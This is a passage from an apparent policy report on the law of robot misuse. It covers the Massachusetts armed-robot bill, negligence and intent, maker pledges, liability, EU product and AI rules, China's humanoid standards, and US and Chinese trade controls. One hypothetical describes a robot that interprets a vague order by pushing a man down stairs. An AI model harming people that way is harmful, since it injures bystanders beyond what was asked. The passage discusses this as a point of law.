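Privacy law varies more from place to place. The EU's data protection rules exempt purely personal or household activities, so they mostly don't apply to a husband who watches his wife through a robot vacuum. The exemption is roughly limited to what happens inside the home. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply it to a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath, and an owner whose robot films people in the street would probably not be exempt either. Inside the home, victims depend on narrower criminal laws, like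 the one that Taiwan's courts applied to the recording from the vacuum.

Under the law of **negligence**, an owner can have to pay for harm that someone else did with his robot. The victim has to show that the owner failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. For example, a man might lend his humanoid to a friend, knowing that a court has ordered the friend to stay away from an ex-wife. American courts call this negligent entrustment. A claim against the owner is useful to victims because they don't need to prove that he wanted anyone hurt, and he may have more money than the friend.

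### Proof, intent and shared control

A criminal court has to be sure which person committed the offence, and two friends sharing a robot's handheld remote can each blame the other. If the prosecution can prove that they planned the act together, both may be guilty whoever was holding the remote.

Traffic law has a partial solution. In Britain, the keeper of a car must tell the police who was driving it at the time of an alleged offence, and refusing is an offence. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this duty in 2007, in a case about speeding drivers. A legislature could similarly require the owner of any robot used in public to tell the police who was controlling it at the time of an alleged offence. This duty would work best for minor offences, because an owner facing prison for an assault would rather take the penalty for staying silent.

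Intent becomes harder to prove when an AI model decides how to carry out an order. It is easy to prove when the order is "Hit that man". The law already treats someone who sends poison through an unsuspecting postman as the poisoner, and a robot that follows a plain order is in much the same position as the postman. But if the owner says "Make him leave" and the robot pushes the man down a flight of stairs, the owner can claim that he expected it to ask politely. A prosecutor would have to show at least that the owner gave the order knowing the robot might use force, for instance because it had shoved a visitor the week before. As robots get better at working out how to reach a goal, operators will be able to give vaguer orders, and this excuse will become more plausible.

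A 2025 Arkansas bill would have made anyone who knowingly directed an armed robot to commit an offence liable "as if the person had personally committed the act" (Arkansas General Assembly, 2025). It would also have set a fine of $5,000 to $25,000 for knowingly modifying a robot's programming in order to harm people or property. An owner who installed a harmful movement or retrained the model for that purpose would have faced the fine even before he hurt anybody, when ordinary law can often do nothing. The state's House of Representatives voted the bill down on 7 April 2025 (Plural Policy, *HB 1504*, 2025).

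Shared control of a robot can also make it harder to assign criminal responsibility. For example, a warehouse manager who wants to intimidate an employee might falsely tell the fleet company that she has agreed to let a robot follow her for a safety study. The company assigns the job and a remote worker steers the robot, both unaware of the lie. The manager can be held responsible even though he never touches the controls, because he used the company and the worker, who were innocent. Responsibility is harder to assign if the worker suspected something and the company ignored the employee's complaint, because both then contributed to the harm without fully intending it.

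Civil law helps the victim more here. When several people cause the same injury, many courts let her collect the full damages from any one of them and leave them to divide the cost among themselves. This makes it worth suing the fleet company even if the manager is mostly to blame.

### The Massachusetts bill

In the United States, Massachusetts has come closest to a general law on robot misuse. In January 2025, Representative Lindsay Sabadosa and Senator Michael Moore filed matching bills, H.1978 and S.1208, both titled *An Act to ensure the responsible use of advanced robotic technologies* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2025). A committee rewrote the House bill that October, and the House passed another rewrite, H.5444, in May 2026 as *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026).

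All the versions define a robotic device as one that can move, navigate or fly and that operates at a distance from its operator "based on commands or in response to sensor data". This covers drones, humanoids, robot vacuums and probably radio-controlled toy cars. The definition includes both remote control and autonomy, so nobody could escape the rules by arguing that the machine was moving by itself.

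The bill defines a weapon as any device designed to threaten, kill, incapacitate or injure a person, such as a gun, an explosive or a chemical irritant. Kitchen knives are designed for preparing food, so a humanoid holding one is probably unarmed under this definition. The original list of examples also included flamethrowers, but the October 2025 draft (Massachusetts Legislature, *An Act relative to civil rights and technology*) removed them and the House did not restore them. A court could still count a flamethrower as a weapon, since the list only gives examples, but a company that sells one on a robot dog for clearing snow would argue that the deletion excludes it.

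**The ban on armed robots** covers making, modifying, selling, transferring, possessing and operating them. Under the House version, a first offence carries 18 months to five years in prison, and the offender must serve at least 18 months. A fourth offence carries up to 15 years. The bill's 2023 predecessor instead set fines of $5,000 to $25,000, according to KERO's *Massachusetts lawmakers want to keep guns out of the hands of robots*. The ban's strongest feature is that it applies to possession, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove who was steering the robot or what anyone meant to do with it.

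**Threats, harassment and restraint** are offences under the bill even when the robot is unarmed. The penalty is up to two and a half years in jail, a fine of up to $1,000, or both, and repeat offenders can get ten years. This raises the maximum jail term for threats from six months but changes little for harassment, which state law already defines the same way and punishes with the same prison terms. The ban on using a robot to restrain somebody, or trying to, is the most useful of these rules, because it would probably cover a humanoid that blocks a bedroom door. But it has no exception for care, so a nurse whose robot held a confused patient back from a staircase would seem to break it.

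These penalties are inconsistent. A hobbyist who tapes pepper spray to a robot dog and never uses it would serve at least 18 months, while a man who traps his partner with an unarmed humanoid might only pay a fine under this bill, though prosecutors could also charge him with an older offence. The bill also misses the best-documented kinds of misuse. Its rules on threats, patterns of harassment and restraint wouldn't cover a single grope, and it doesn't mention secret filming by a private person. Victims would have to rely on Massachusetts's other laws on indecent assault and secret nude filming.

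The law would not apply at all to the US defence department, the Massachusetts National Guard or defence contractors working on robots within their federal contracts. The state attorney general could also grant waivers to defence contractors and to people developing technology to counter the arming of robots, as well as for education or entertainment. An art collective, for example, would need a waiver to put a paintball gun on a robot dog.

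Police may use armed robots to dispose of explosives and to destroy property when somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. This exception does not cover force against a person, so a killing like the one in Dallas would apparently be illegal. News coverage has made the exception sound wider. For example, the Athol Daily News' *House approves weaponized drone bill to address real threats* (2026) describes it as allowing armed robots for "bomb disposal or imminent threats".

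The House created some doubt about whether the weapons ban covers police. Earlier versions banned armed robots for any person "whether or not acting under color of law", so officials could not use their office as an excuse. The House removed those words from the weapons ban but kept them in the clause on threats and harassment, so a police lawyer could argue that the ban no longer binds officers. The argument is weak, because the exceptions for police would then be pointless, but legislators could end it by restoring the phrase.

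The exception for police training also contains a clear mistake. It allows training for the uses in "clauses (ii) and (iii)", but (iii) is the training clause itself and bomb disposal is in (i). Read literally, the exception lets officers practise blowing open a door but not disposing of a bomb. Every version since January 2025 has the same error.

The table shows the other main changes. A disrupter is a tool that disables a bomb, often by firing a jet of water at it.

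| Provision | Bills of January 2025 | House version of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Necessary for criminal punishment | Necessary for any violation |
| Suspended sentence for a first weapons offence | Not ruled out | Ruled out |
| Police warrant | For any robot, where an officer would need one | Only for a robot with a weapon or disrupter |
| Quarterly police reports | Every use of a robot | Only uses of a robot with a weapon or disrupter |
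| State rules on police use | Optional | Compulsory |

The changes to warrants and reports are a loss. Representative Michael Day told the House that police would need a warrant to send in a drone or robot wherever they would need one to enter in person, according to the Athol Daily News. But the text he was presenting applies that rule only to robots with a weapon or disrupter. Constitutional limits on searches still apply to robots that carry only a camera, so police could not send one into a flat at will. But the public would no longer learn how often police use such robots, or why.

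Even the original warrant rule might not have been enough. The Policing Project, which drafts model rules for police, based its own clause on an earlier Massachusetts bill but warned that treating robots like human officers may not protect people's rights. Officers need no warrant to look at a house from the street, and under the same rule a robot could watch one all night for a month.

Anyone harmed by a violation could sue for damages or a court order, and a losing defendant would pay the plaintiff's legal fees. Without that fee rule, a harassment victim who had suffered badly might still have too small a claim to interest a lawyer. To win under the House version, a victim would have to prove that the defendant knew what he was doing, which the 2025 bills arguably did not require (see the first row of the table).

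### What became of the bill

The Massachusetts House passed H.5444 by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Ways and Means Committee the next day. In *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), the law firm Mintz wrote that the bill would probably have to pass by 31 July, when the formal session ended, alone or as part of a larger economic development bill.

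The bill seems to have missed that deadline. The legislative tracker LegiScan, in *MA H5444* (2026), still showed it in the same committee at the end of August. On 30 November, Guariglia wrote in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (2026) that Americans were realising that no laws protected them from armed police drones and robots. That overlooks San Francisco's ban, but it is consistent with the bill still being stalled. The Senate can pass the bill in an informal session until early January 2027, though one senator's objection could stop it there. After that, the sponsors would have to start again.

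### Arguments over the bill

Boston Dynamics and the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, were unusual allies in supporting the bill. The ACLU argued that it would protect the public while giving robot companies a stable and predictable market, and Boston Dynamics made nearly the same argument. The company had also helped develop the legislation, according to a statement published in The Robot Report.

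Boston Dynamics has an obvious interest in the ban. It already forbids its customers to arm its robots, so the ban would cost it almost nothing, and a frightening video of any armed robot dog hurts its sales. That doesn't make the argument wrong, since a company that wants to behave well is better off if its competitors have to do the same.

Day gave the House two examples of the threat: a Tennessee man preparing to attack an electricity substation with a drone bomb, and an Arizona teenager who planned to attack a pride parade the same way. Neither carried out the attack, so existing law evidently worked in both cases. A ban on possession would still help police who find an armed drone but can't yet show what it was for.

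The most influential objection came from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a similar bill in September 2024 after both chambers had approved it unanimously. Police Magazine (2024) reports that he wanted police to remain free to use robots with less-lethal force, for example to drive an armed suspect out of a building. This objection is reasonable for tear gas, but it supports adding another exception to the bill rather than leaving every private owner free to arm a robot.

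Critics on the other side think that bills like this one place too much trust in the police. EFF, the digital rights group where Guariglia works, wants bans to cover drones as well as ground robots, and to rule out pepper spray, tasers and rubber bullets as well as lethal force. Its examples include Campus Guardian Angel, a company that planned to test drones in Georgia and Florida schools that would crash into a gunman and spray him with irritants. The Massachusetts bill would block the spray, because irritants count as weapons and a private company isn't a police force, but it probably wouldn't block the crashing, which requires no weapon.

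### Other states, Shanghai and Britain

US federal law already forbids flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without approval from the Federal Aviation Administration, and sets a penalty of up to $25,000. State bills would therefore have the most effect on ground robots, which have no such rule.

No attempt outside Massachusetts has got as far in the past two years. Newsom's veto had suggested that the police exception was the main obstacle in California. Legislators then tried a much milder bill, which removed that obstacle by exempting government employees entirely and set fines of only $100 to $2,000. It still died in February 2026 after a committee held it back, according to GovBuddy's *SB 93* (2026).

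New York State's bill would ban civilians from arming robots, with penalties of $25,000 to $100,000, and would let police use armed robots against bombs or, in an emergency, against property. LegiList's *A 399* (2025) showed it in committee in January 2026. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* compares it with a Montana proposal that would ban everyone, including the police, from arming robots, and a Rhode Island one that would ban police from acquiring any robot dogs or drones. None of these had passed. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a New York group opposed to police surveillance, told the magazine that the New York bill was an important step but that legislators also had to deal with robots that watch people. USA Today's *NYC bill would ban NYPD use of armed robots in policing* (2026) reported in May that New York City has a narrower proposal, which would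 ban its police from using armed robots.

In July 2024, five Shanghai organisations, including the Shanghai Law Society and an AI industry association, published guidelines for humanoid robots at the city's annual AI conference. Under the guidelines, makers should ensure that their robots protect human dignity and don't threaten human security. Makers should also set up systems for risk warnings and emergencies, and train users to operate the robots ethically and lawfully.

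The guidelines are voluntary, and "dignity" is too vague for a maker to know which features to leave out. Training users will do little to stop someone who wants to frighten a neighbour with a robot. But the guidelines cover more than the American bills in one respect, because using a robot to grope or humiliate somebody violates human dignity even if the robot is unarmed and it happens only once.

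Britain appears to have no rules written specifically for robots that walk around in public. Its Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 deals with self-driving vehicles on roads, and pavement delivery robots have operated largely by agreement with local councils. The laws on assault and harassment apply in full, but Britain lacks safeguards that work before someone gets hurt. A British police officer who sees teenagers marching a humanoid through a crowd has no robot licence or registration number to check, and may have to wait for an offence before acting.

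### Contracts and terms of sale

A maker can forbid misuse without waiting for a law. Besides banning weapons, Boston Dynamics tells customers not to use its robots to violate privacy or civil rights laws. The privacy rule is useful because most of the American bills don't cover privacy.

The main penalty is to withdraw the customer's software licence, which Boston Dynamics has said it will do to anyone who arms its robots, according to the ACLU of Florida. The customer owns the hardware but usually only has permission to use the software. If the maker ends that permission, it can refuse updates, repairs and technical help, and can sue a customer who keeps running the software. This is a serious threat to an electricity company with forty robots, but much less so to someone with one robot who never planned to use the maker's support.

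Contracts have other limits as safeguards. The maker can't enforce its terms until it learns of the misuse, and it usually sees only what appears online. A person who buys the robot second-hand hasn't agreed to the terms. The victim normally can't enforce the terms because she isn't a party to the contract. The maker also has little reason to sue on her behalf if doing so would publicize what its product did.

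Some makers do little to restrict how buyers use their robots. Unitree asks buyers on its product pages to "refrain from making any dangerous modifications", but this is a request and not clearly a condition of sale. Others have changed their minds about restrictions. EFF recounts that in 2026 the chief executive of Skydio, a large supplier of drones to American police, said the company had been wrong to suggest it would stop the military from arming its drones, and called such restrictions by suppliers "ultimately misguided". He was talking about military use, but EFF is right that whether American police get armed drones now depends heavily on decisions by executives like him.

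**Customer screening** means asking who is buying a robot and why before selling it. This is practical for a company that sells a few thousand expensive machines directly to businesses, but hardly practical for a $5,000 humanoid sold online. Buyers can also lie about their purpose. Makers could screen only buyers of the versions with full system access, which fewer people need and which are the most dangerous if misused. Universities would accept having to fill in a form and answer questions by phone.

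### The 2022 pledge

In October 2022, Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree pledged in an open letter not to arm their general-purpose robots. They also promised not to support others in doing so, to review customers' intended uses "when possible", and to look into technical safeguards. They called on policymakers to help, and said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

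Since then, armed robots that look like the products of one signatory, Unitree, have appeared several times. The best known is the robot dog with a rifle that Chinese troops displayed in 2024. In 2023, US Marines fired a rocket launcher from a robot dog that also resembled a Unitree model, and the base of the flamethrower dog on sale in Ohio resembles one too. These identifications rest on the robots' appearance, so one or two may be wrong. There seem to have been no comparable reports about the other five companies' robots since the letter.

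None of this shows that Unitree broke its promise. No public evidence suggests that it fitted the weapons or knew what the buyers intended, and the letter promised to review customers only where possible. But a company can keep such a pledge and still protect hardly anyone. Unitree's robots were the cheapest and most widely sold of any signatory's, it had the least control over who bought them, and they are the ones people armed. High prices probably explain Boston Dynamics' better record as much as its principles do.

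The letter is also not enforced. No outside body checks whether the companies review their customers, and a company that stopped would face embarrassment at most. A stronger version would commit each signatory to stop supplying any dealer whose robots are found with weapons, and to publish how many sales it had refused. Even this version would not bind companies that never signed, such as Ghost Robotics.

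### Who should pay

The operator should be the first to pay the victim's medical bills, because he chose to do the harm. A prison sentence doesn't cover those bills, but nearly every legal system already allows the victim to sue him. A lawsuit won't compensate her if she can't identify him or if he has no money, which is likely if he is a minor.

Making the owner pay, whoever was steering, solves the first problem, because the victim only has to show whose robot it was. It also gives owners a good reason to remove old logins and to think before lending the robot out. Germany's rule for cars sensibly makes an exception when someone uses a car without the keeper's knowledge and consent. That person is then liable instead, unless the keeper's carelessness made it possible.

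The rule would need to change for robots that remote workers can control. If a company's employee uses a home robot to injure the owner's guest, it would be absurd to make the owner pay for the harm. The company should count as the keeper for as long as its worker has control.

Makers' liability is about to expand in the EU under a revised product liability directive, which applies to products that go on sale from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, and victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If a defect and another person's act together caused an injury, the other person's share of the blame doesn't reduce what the maker owes the victim. So if a court decided that a humanoid was defective because no bystander could stop it, the maker might owe full compensation for an assault the owner committed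 with it.

Makers will reply that a robot isn't defective because a criminal used it, any more than a kitchen knife is. That is a fair answer for a knife. It is weaker for a machine whose maker could have restricted it, and can still update it, after seeing what people do with it. American courts sometimes judge carelessness with a rule from 1947, under which someone is negligent for omitting a precaution if

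B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent and L the size of that harm. Suppose that a large stop button costs $3 per robot and would prevent a $50,000 injury on one robot in 10,000. P × L is then $5, so leaving the button out would be negligent. The figures are invented, and a real court would struggle most with P, because nobody knows how common operator misuse is.

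The directive doesn't help most victims of spying, because it covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not a violation of privacy by itself. Too much liability is also a risk. A maker that had to pay for everything its customers did would lock its robots as tightly as it could, which would hinder repair and research and weaken owners' control over them.

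Compulsory insurance would ensure there is money to compensate victims. Germany already requires it for drones. But ordinary liability policies don't cover deliberate harm, and operator misuse is deliberate by definition. Motor insurance has addressed this problem. If a driver in Germany runs someone over on purpose and the insurer refuses to pay, a fund financed by motor insurers can compensate the victim. English courts reached a similar result in the 1960s for a security guard deliberately injured by a driver.

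A fund of this kind for robots would be cheap if misuse is rare. With the same invented figures, and assuming one such injury per 10,000 robots each year, it would cost $5 per robot a year plus administration. It wouldn't deter a malicious owner much, since everyone else would share the cost, so the fund should be able to recover the money from him. Insurers could charge less for robots with a reliable event log, because the log would make it easier to work out whom to pursue.

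None of these options does much to prevent misuse by the police. American officers can often defeat a lawsuit by arguing that no earlier case had clearly established that their conduct was illegal, and very few cases have involved robots. A statute that lists what police robots may not do and lets victims sue would give courts a clear rule to apply.

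## Rules on which robots may be sold

A rule on sale can require the maker to build in a safeguard that the operator would never have chosen. The safeguard is there before the robot is sold, so a victim doesn't first have to find the owner and prove what he intended. But most of these rules protect owners against strangers, or countries against foreign makers, and few restrain the owner, who is the maker's customer.

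| Regime | Applies from | Mainly restrains | Leaves largely free |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Intruders, and owners who loosen safety limits | Spying; robots built specially for police or armies |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027, with some reporting duties since September 2026 | Intruders and careless makers | Anyone with a valid login |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Employers, companies and public bodies | Private people at home; armies |
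| China's humanoid standards | No date yet; a plan open for comment | Makers and companies that handle robots' data | The state, and probably users who target bystanders |
| US listing of foreign robots | 28 July 2026 | Foreign makers with remote access | American owners and makers; federal agencies |
| China's export controls | 29 December 2026 | Foreign buyers of capable legged robots | Operators inside China |

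### The EU's Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, replaces a 2006 directive that dealt almost entirely with accidents. The regulation also covers tampering.

Makers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption. The robot must record evidence of any change to that software or its settings, legitimate or not. Its control system must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Third parties include hackers, but the term is hard to apply to the robot's owner, so a maker could comply without considering what a malicious customer might do.

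Another requirement does restrict owners, and it is probably the strongest protection against them in EU product law. The maker sets the limits of the robot's safety functions when it assesses the risks, and operators must not be able to change the settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. The robot should therefore not have a menu option that lets its owner run the arms at full speed near people.

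Robots whose behaviour develops through learning must also stay within a defined task and movement space. For a warehouse robot, the task might be moving crates and the space might be aisles 1 to 12. The maker would have to build in these limits, which would stop a manager from making the robot follow an employee to the car park. For a general-purpose humanoid, the maker may define the task as housework and the space as the whole home. Those limits would not stop someone from making the robot stand in a doorway so that a partner can't leave. It is also debatable whether the rule covers a robot whose model stops learning before sale, since its behaviour may not count as developing.

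The regulation covers injury and damage to health, so it does little against spying or groping that causes no injury. It excludes machinery designed specifically for the police or the military, and domestic appliances that fall under the EU's radio equipment rules. Robot vacuums are therefore excluded, and the maker of a home humanoid might argue that its product is an appliance too. Since August 2025, the radio rules have required internet-connected devices to protect personal data and privacy, but these requirements are aimed at the same outsiders that passwords keep out.

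Under the regulation, a company that substantially modifies a robot, for instance by installing software that creates a new hazard, takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer, but a private person who does the same to his own robot for his own use does not. This exemption is reasonable for hobbyists, who could hardly produce a manufacturer's paperwork, but it also means that the regulation mostly stops applying once a malicious private owner starts modifying his robot.

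### The Cyber Resilience Act protects the user

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly every product that connects to a network, including robot vacuums. Most of it applies from 11 December 2027. Makers will then have to sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Security should improve considerably in companion robots like Eiliko, whose maker left the whole fleet open to a stranger.

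The Act does much less to guard against operators, because it treats the user as the person to protect. Makers have to guard commands, programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user". The product must record relevant activity, such as access to data, but the user must be able to opt out. Users must also have an easy way to delete all their data permanently. These rules are sensible for an honest owner worried about the maker, but an abusive owner could use the opt-out and the deletion option to avoid leaving evidence.

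The Taoyuan couple would have been a difficult case for this law. The husband would have counted as a user because he had a valid login, but his wife would also have counted as one, and the Act has no rule for users who want opposite things. A maker could solve this by requiring every account holder to agree before anyone turns off the record, but nothing obliges it to.

### The AI Act and the conflict over records

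The AI Act comes closest to regulating operators as well as makers. It places duties on "deployers", meaning companies, public bodies and others that use AI systems. But it exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the husband in Taoyuan would have had no duties under it.

Some practices have been illegal since February 2025. An employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a warehouse robot that watched staff for signs of discontent would already break the law. Most of the other duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These can be systems with certain uses, such as monitoring workers' performance, or systems that perform a safety function in a regulated product. A model that only plans household chores may not qualify as high-risk.

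Makers of high-risk systems must assess foreseeable misuse, keep automatic logs and make sure that a person can intervene or stop the system. Deployers must follow the maker's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and tell workers before using it on them. A manager who wanted to track one employee with a camera robot would have to tell the employee first. That would defeat the purpose of secret tracking, but it would do less to stop a manager who wanted the employee to feel watched.

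These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for high-risk uses and August 2027 for AI in products. An amendment that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 postpones them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Under the amendment, the Act also no longer applies directly to machinery, and the European Commission can add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The protection for most robots covered by that regulation will therefore depend on which requirements the Commission adds.

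Removing machinery from the AI Act addresses a 2025 complaint by Perlo and colleagues that the Act's overlap with the Machinery Regulation "creates confusing and tangled requirements". The two laws' periods for keeping records, for example, seem to contradict each other. The Machinery Regulation requires data on the decisions of safety software that learns to stay available for one year, while the AI Act requires makers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep their logs for at least six months.

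A company can satisfy both laws by keeping everything for a year, because six months is only a minimum. This is harder in practice because the two sets of records overlap but aren't the same. One shows why a robot braked when a person stepped in front of it, and the other is a more general history of how the system operated. If both are stored on the same robot, a hospital that deletes its logs after six months may also delete data that the maker needed for a year. Companies also have a reason to delete data sooner, since under EU data protection law they shouldn't keep personal data for longer than they need it.

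The periods for keeping these records were not chosen with victims of misuse in mind. Suppose someone uses a robot to intimidate a colleague in January and she complains in September. The six-month log may be gone by then. The one-year data may survive, but they would mainly show how the safety software reacted, and the Machinery Regulation allows their use only for showing the authorities that the machine met the rules. The most useful record for her might be the log of interventions and new versions of safety software, which makers must keep available for five years. It could show that somebody had altered the robot shortly before the incident.

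### China's nine planned standards

On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed nine mandatory national standards specifically for humanoid robots. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, says the public comment period, from 3 to 9 December, is for the plan to draft the standards. The final texts don't exist yet, so nobody has to comply with them.

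One of China's nine proposed mandatory standards for humanoid robots covers ethics. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) lists the subjects of the other eight as electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording, and management of the whole machine. Chinese law forbids making, selling or importing products that don't meet a mandatory standard, so the proposed standards would have far more force than the voluntary guidelines published in Shanghai in 2024. Products made for export only have to meet what their contracts specify. An exported humanoid might therefore lack the safeguards, although makers may find it cheaper to build one version for every market.

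The ethics standard would require every humanoid to carry a unique identifier, similar to a car's chassis number, that nobody can alter. Stan explains that this should let investigators trace an incident to whoever was responsible. It would help most when a robot has been resold or abandoned, provided that somebody keeps an up-to-date register of owners. The identifier alone would not show who was controlling the robot. It would also give the Chinese state a convenient way to find out who owns a robot seen at a protest.

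The rule on **consent before intimate contact** might not cover the Cologne case. According to Xinhua, the user would have to actively confirm intimate physical interaction. The teenager with the remote was the user and the girl was a bystander, so under a literal reading he could have confirmed the contact on her behalf. Changing "user" to "the person the robot touches" would fix the wording, but the robot would still need a model that checks every movement, including those from a joystick or a stored gesture.

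The standard mainly addresses what robots do to their users, which helps explain the wording. Humanoids would have to keep reminding people that they are robots for as long as they are switched on. They would need a single control that turns off their emotional mode, and they could not encourage users to depend on them. Makers are also operators, and these rules would restrain those that profit from lonely customers but would not protect people whom a user wants to harm.

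Requiring automatic protection in private settings could be the most valuable rule for victims of spying. Making robots stop recording and block live viewing whenever they enter a bathroom or see someone undressed would have prevented the iRobot leak and probably the recording for which the husband in Taoyuan was convicted. The protection would have to apply to every account, including the owner's and the maker's, but Xinhua's summary doesn't mention whether anyone could override it. Carers may need an exception, for instance when a robot helps a disabled person to wash, and it would need a limit that an abuser couldn't switch off.

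The rules on data would require informed consent, encrypted storage of faces and other biometric data, and deletion within set periods. When a robot reaches the end of its life, its data would have to be destroyed beyond recovery. The standard would set duties for developers, makers, operating companies, regulators and recyclers, so a recycler could no longer sell a robot's memory with a family's floor plan still on it. But a robot resold between neighbours has not reached the end of its life, so it could still carry the previous household's recordings.

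The separate standard on data recording may settle how to reconcile deleting data with tracing misuse, and it deserves at least as much attention as the widely reported emotional switch. Stan reports that UBTech, Unitree and Agibot, three of China's main humanoid makers, are helping to draft the ethics standard. The companies know what is technically possible, but they also have an interest in rules that a cheap robot can meet.

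### How the American listing blocks a sale

The United States has regulated robots by where they are made rather than by their safeguards. On 28 July 2026, the communications regulator, the FCC (2026), put all foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" on its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable risk to national security. A group of federal agencies convened by the White House had made that judgment the day before in a national security determination, which the FCC concluded it was legally required to follow.

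The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) can block the sale of a robot because nearly all electronic devices emit radio waves. Each new model, however safe, needs the FCC's authorisation before anyone may import, advertise or sell it in the country. This is normally a routine technical check for interference, but the FCC can't authorise equipment on the Covered List, and every applicant has to certify that its product isn't on it.

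Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, a law firm's summary, sets out the definition in the determination. An advanced robotic device is a mobile machine that

- can move, navigate or avoid obstacles on the ground;
- operates at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, following commands, sensor data or both;
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station; and
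- contains a sensor that perceives its surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its navigation, data collection or remote operation.

The second condition is close to the definition in the Massachusetts bill. The network condition makes this a rule about remote access. The rule doesn't cover a robot that never goes online, though its owner could misuse it just as easily.

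The definition excludes road vehicles, trains, underwater vehicles, medical devices such as surgical robots and powered wheelchairs, and industrial arms fixed in one place. It also excludes drones, because a separate entry has covered foreign-made drones since December 2025. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that robot vacuums and lawn mowers are included if they meet the definition.

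A robot counts as "foreign-produced" unless it is manufactured in the United States and domestic components make up more than 65% of its total component cost. For example, a humanoid assembled in Texas from $2,000 worth of parts, $1,200 worth of them American, is foreign-produced because its domestic share is 60%. Steptoe reports that the threshold rises to 75% in 2029, but K&L Gates gives a figure of 70%, citing the FCC's published answers.

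Parts from allied countries count as foreign too, so a German gearbox is treated the same as a Chinese one. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) contrasts this with the rules for defence purchases, which give credit for components from countries that have agreements with the United States.

The maker of a foreign robot can ask for a conditional approval, which only the Department of War can grant. The department must receive the application by 1 January 2028. Applicants must disclose their owners, directors, suppliers and any foreign government influence. They must also present a plan for manufacturing in the United States, including how many people they will hire and how much factory space they will add. Sidley describes the process as industrial policy. The required information, as Steptoe lists it, does not cover whether an owner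 can disable the robot's limits or whether a bystander can stop it.

### Robots that already have approval

The listing applies only to new models. Shops can keep importing and selling models the FCC had already authorised, and people can keep using the robots they own (FCC, 2026). Emerson Alden of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the ban, names Unitree's G1 humanoid among the robots still on sale (Alden, in *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots*). The listing doesn't affect sales to federal agencies or their use of robots. A company can also import up to 4,000 units of a new model for testing and research, although the FCC has proposed cutting this to 40.

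The FCC issued a waiver for some updates on the same day. Rules in force since December 2025 stop makers from using the normal procedures to modify listed equipment, including equipment authorised earlier. Sidley points out that without the waiver, an approved robot could not have received even a security patch. Until at least 1 January 2029, the FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software and firmware updates that reduce harm to consumers, including those that fix flaws or keep the robot working with new operating systems.

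The waiver was necessary because an unpatched robot is an easy target for intruders. But it also allows foreign makers to keep sending updates to all their approved robots in the country for at least two more years. Updates were the government's main worry, because a foreign maker that wanted to take over its robots would use one to do it.

The waiver does not cover hardware, so the maker of an approved humanoid would apparently need separate permission to add a large stop button to its chest or a shutter to its camera. In this respect, the listing could make an existing robot harder to safeguard against misuse by its owner.

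The chipmaker Intel was among the first to ask for a waiver. It told the FCC that its factory robots might miss equipment updates, which could hinder US chip production (Hess, 2026, *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban, citing impact on*). On 22 October the agency gave it a one-year waiver to prevent disruption for Intel's customers (Reuters, 2026, *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices*). This appears to be the waiver that Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) describes as the first to allow hardware changes to an approved robot.

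### China's export controls on legged robots

The United States restricts robot imports, and China will soon restrict some exports. On 30 November, China's commerce ministry announced that exporters of certain legged robots will need a licence from 29 December 2026. Slashdot's *China Curbs Some Humanoid Robot Exports Over Security Concerns* (2026) quotes Bloomberg's report that the rules cover humanoids and robot dogs with possible military uses, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, as well as some robotic joints, software and technology for legged robots. Whether a robot needs a licence depends on its weight, speed, range, operating temperature, communications, and ability to jump or climb.

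These controls address what buyers do with the robots, which the makers' 2022 pledge left open. China's export control law requires exporters to submit documents showing who will use the goods and for what, and foreign users must promise not to change the use or pass the goods on without permission. None of the other regimes described here requires anyone to ask who is buying the robot.

The promise is hard to enforce once a robot has left China, and a dealer can lie about the customer. Cheap humanoids may also fall below the thresholds. If so, a teenager could still buy one to harass people in the street, while a foreign bomb squad would have to wait for a licence. The controls also don't restrict China's own forces. The rules are meant to protect China's security, so keeping robots away from abusive owners abroad would be a side effect.

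### The case for the American ban

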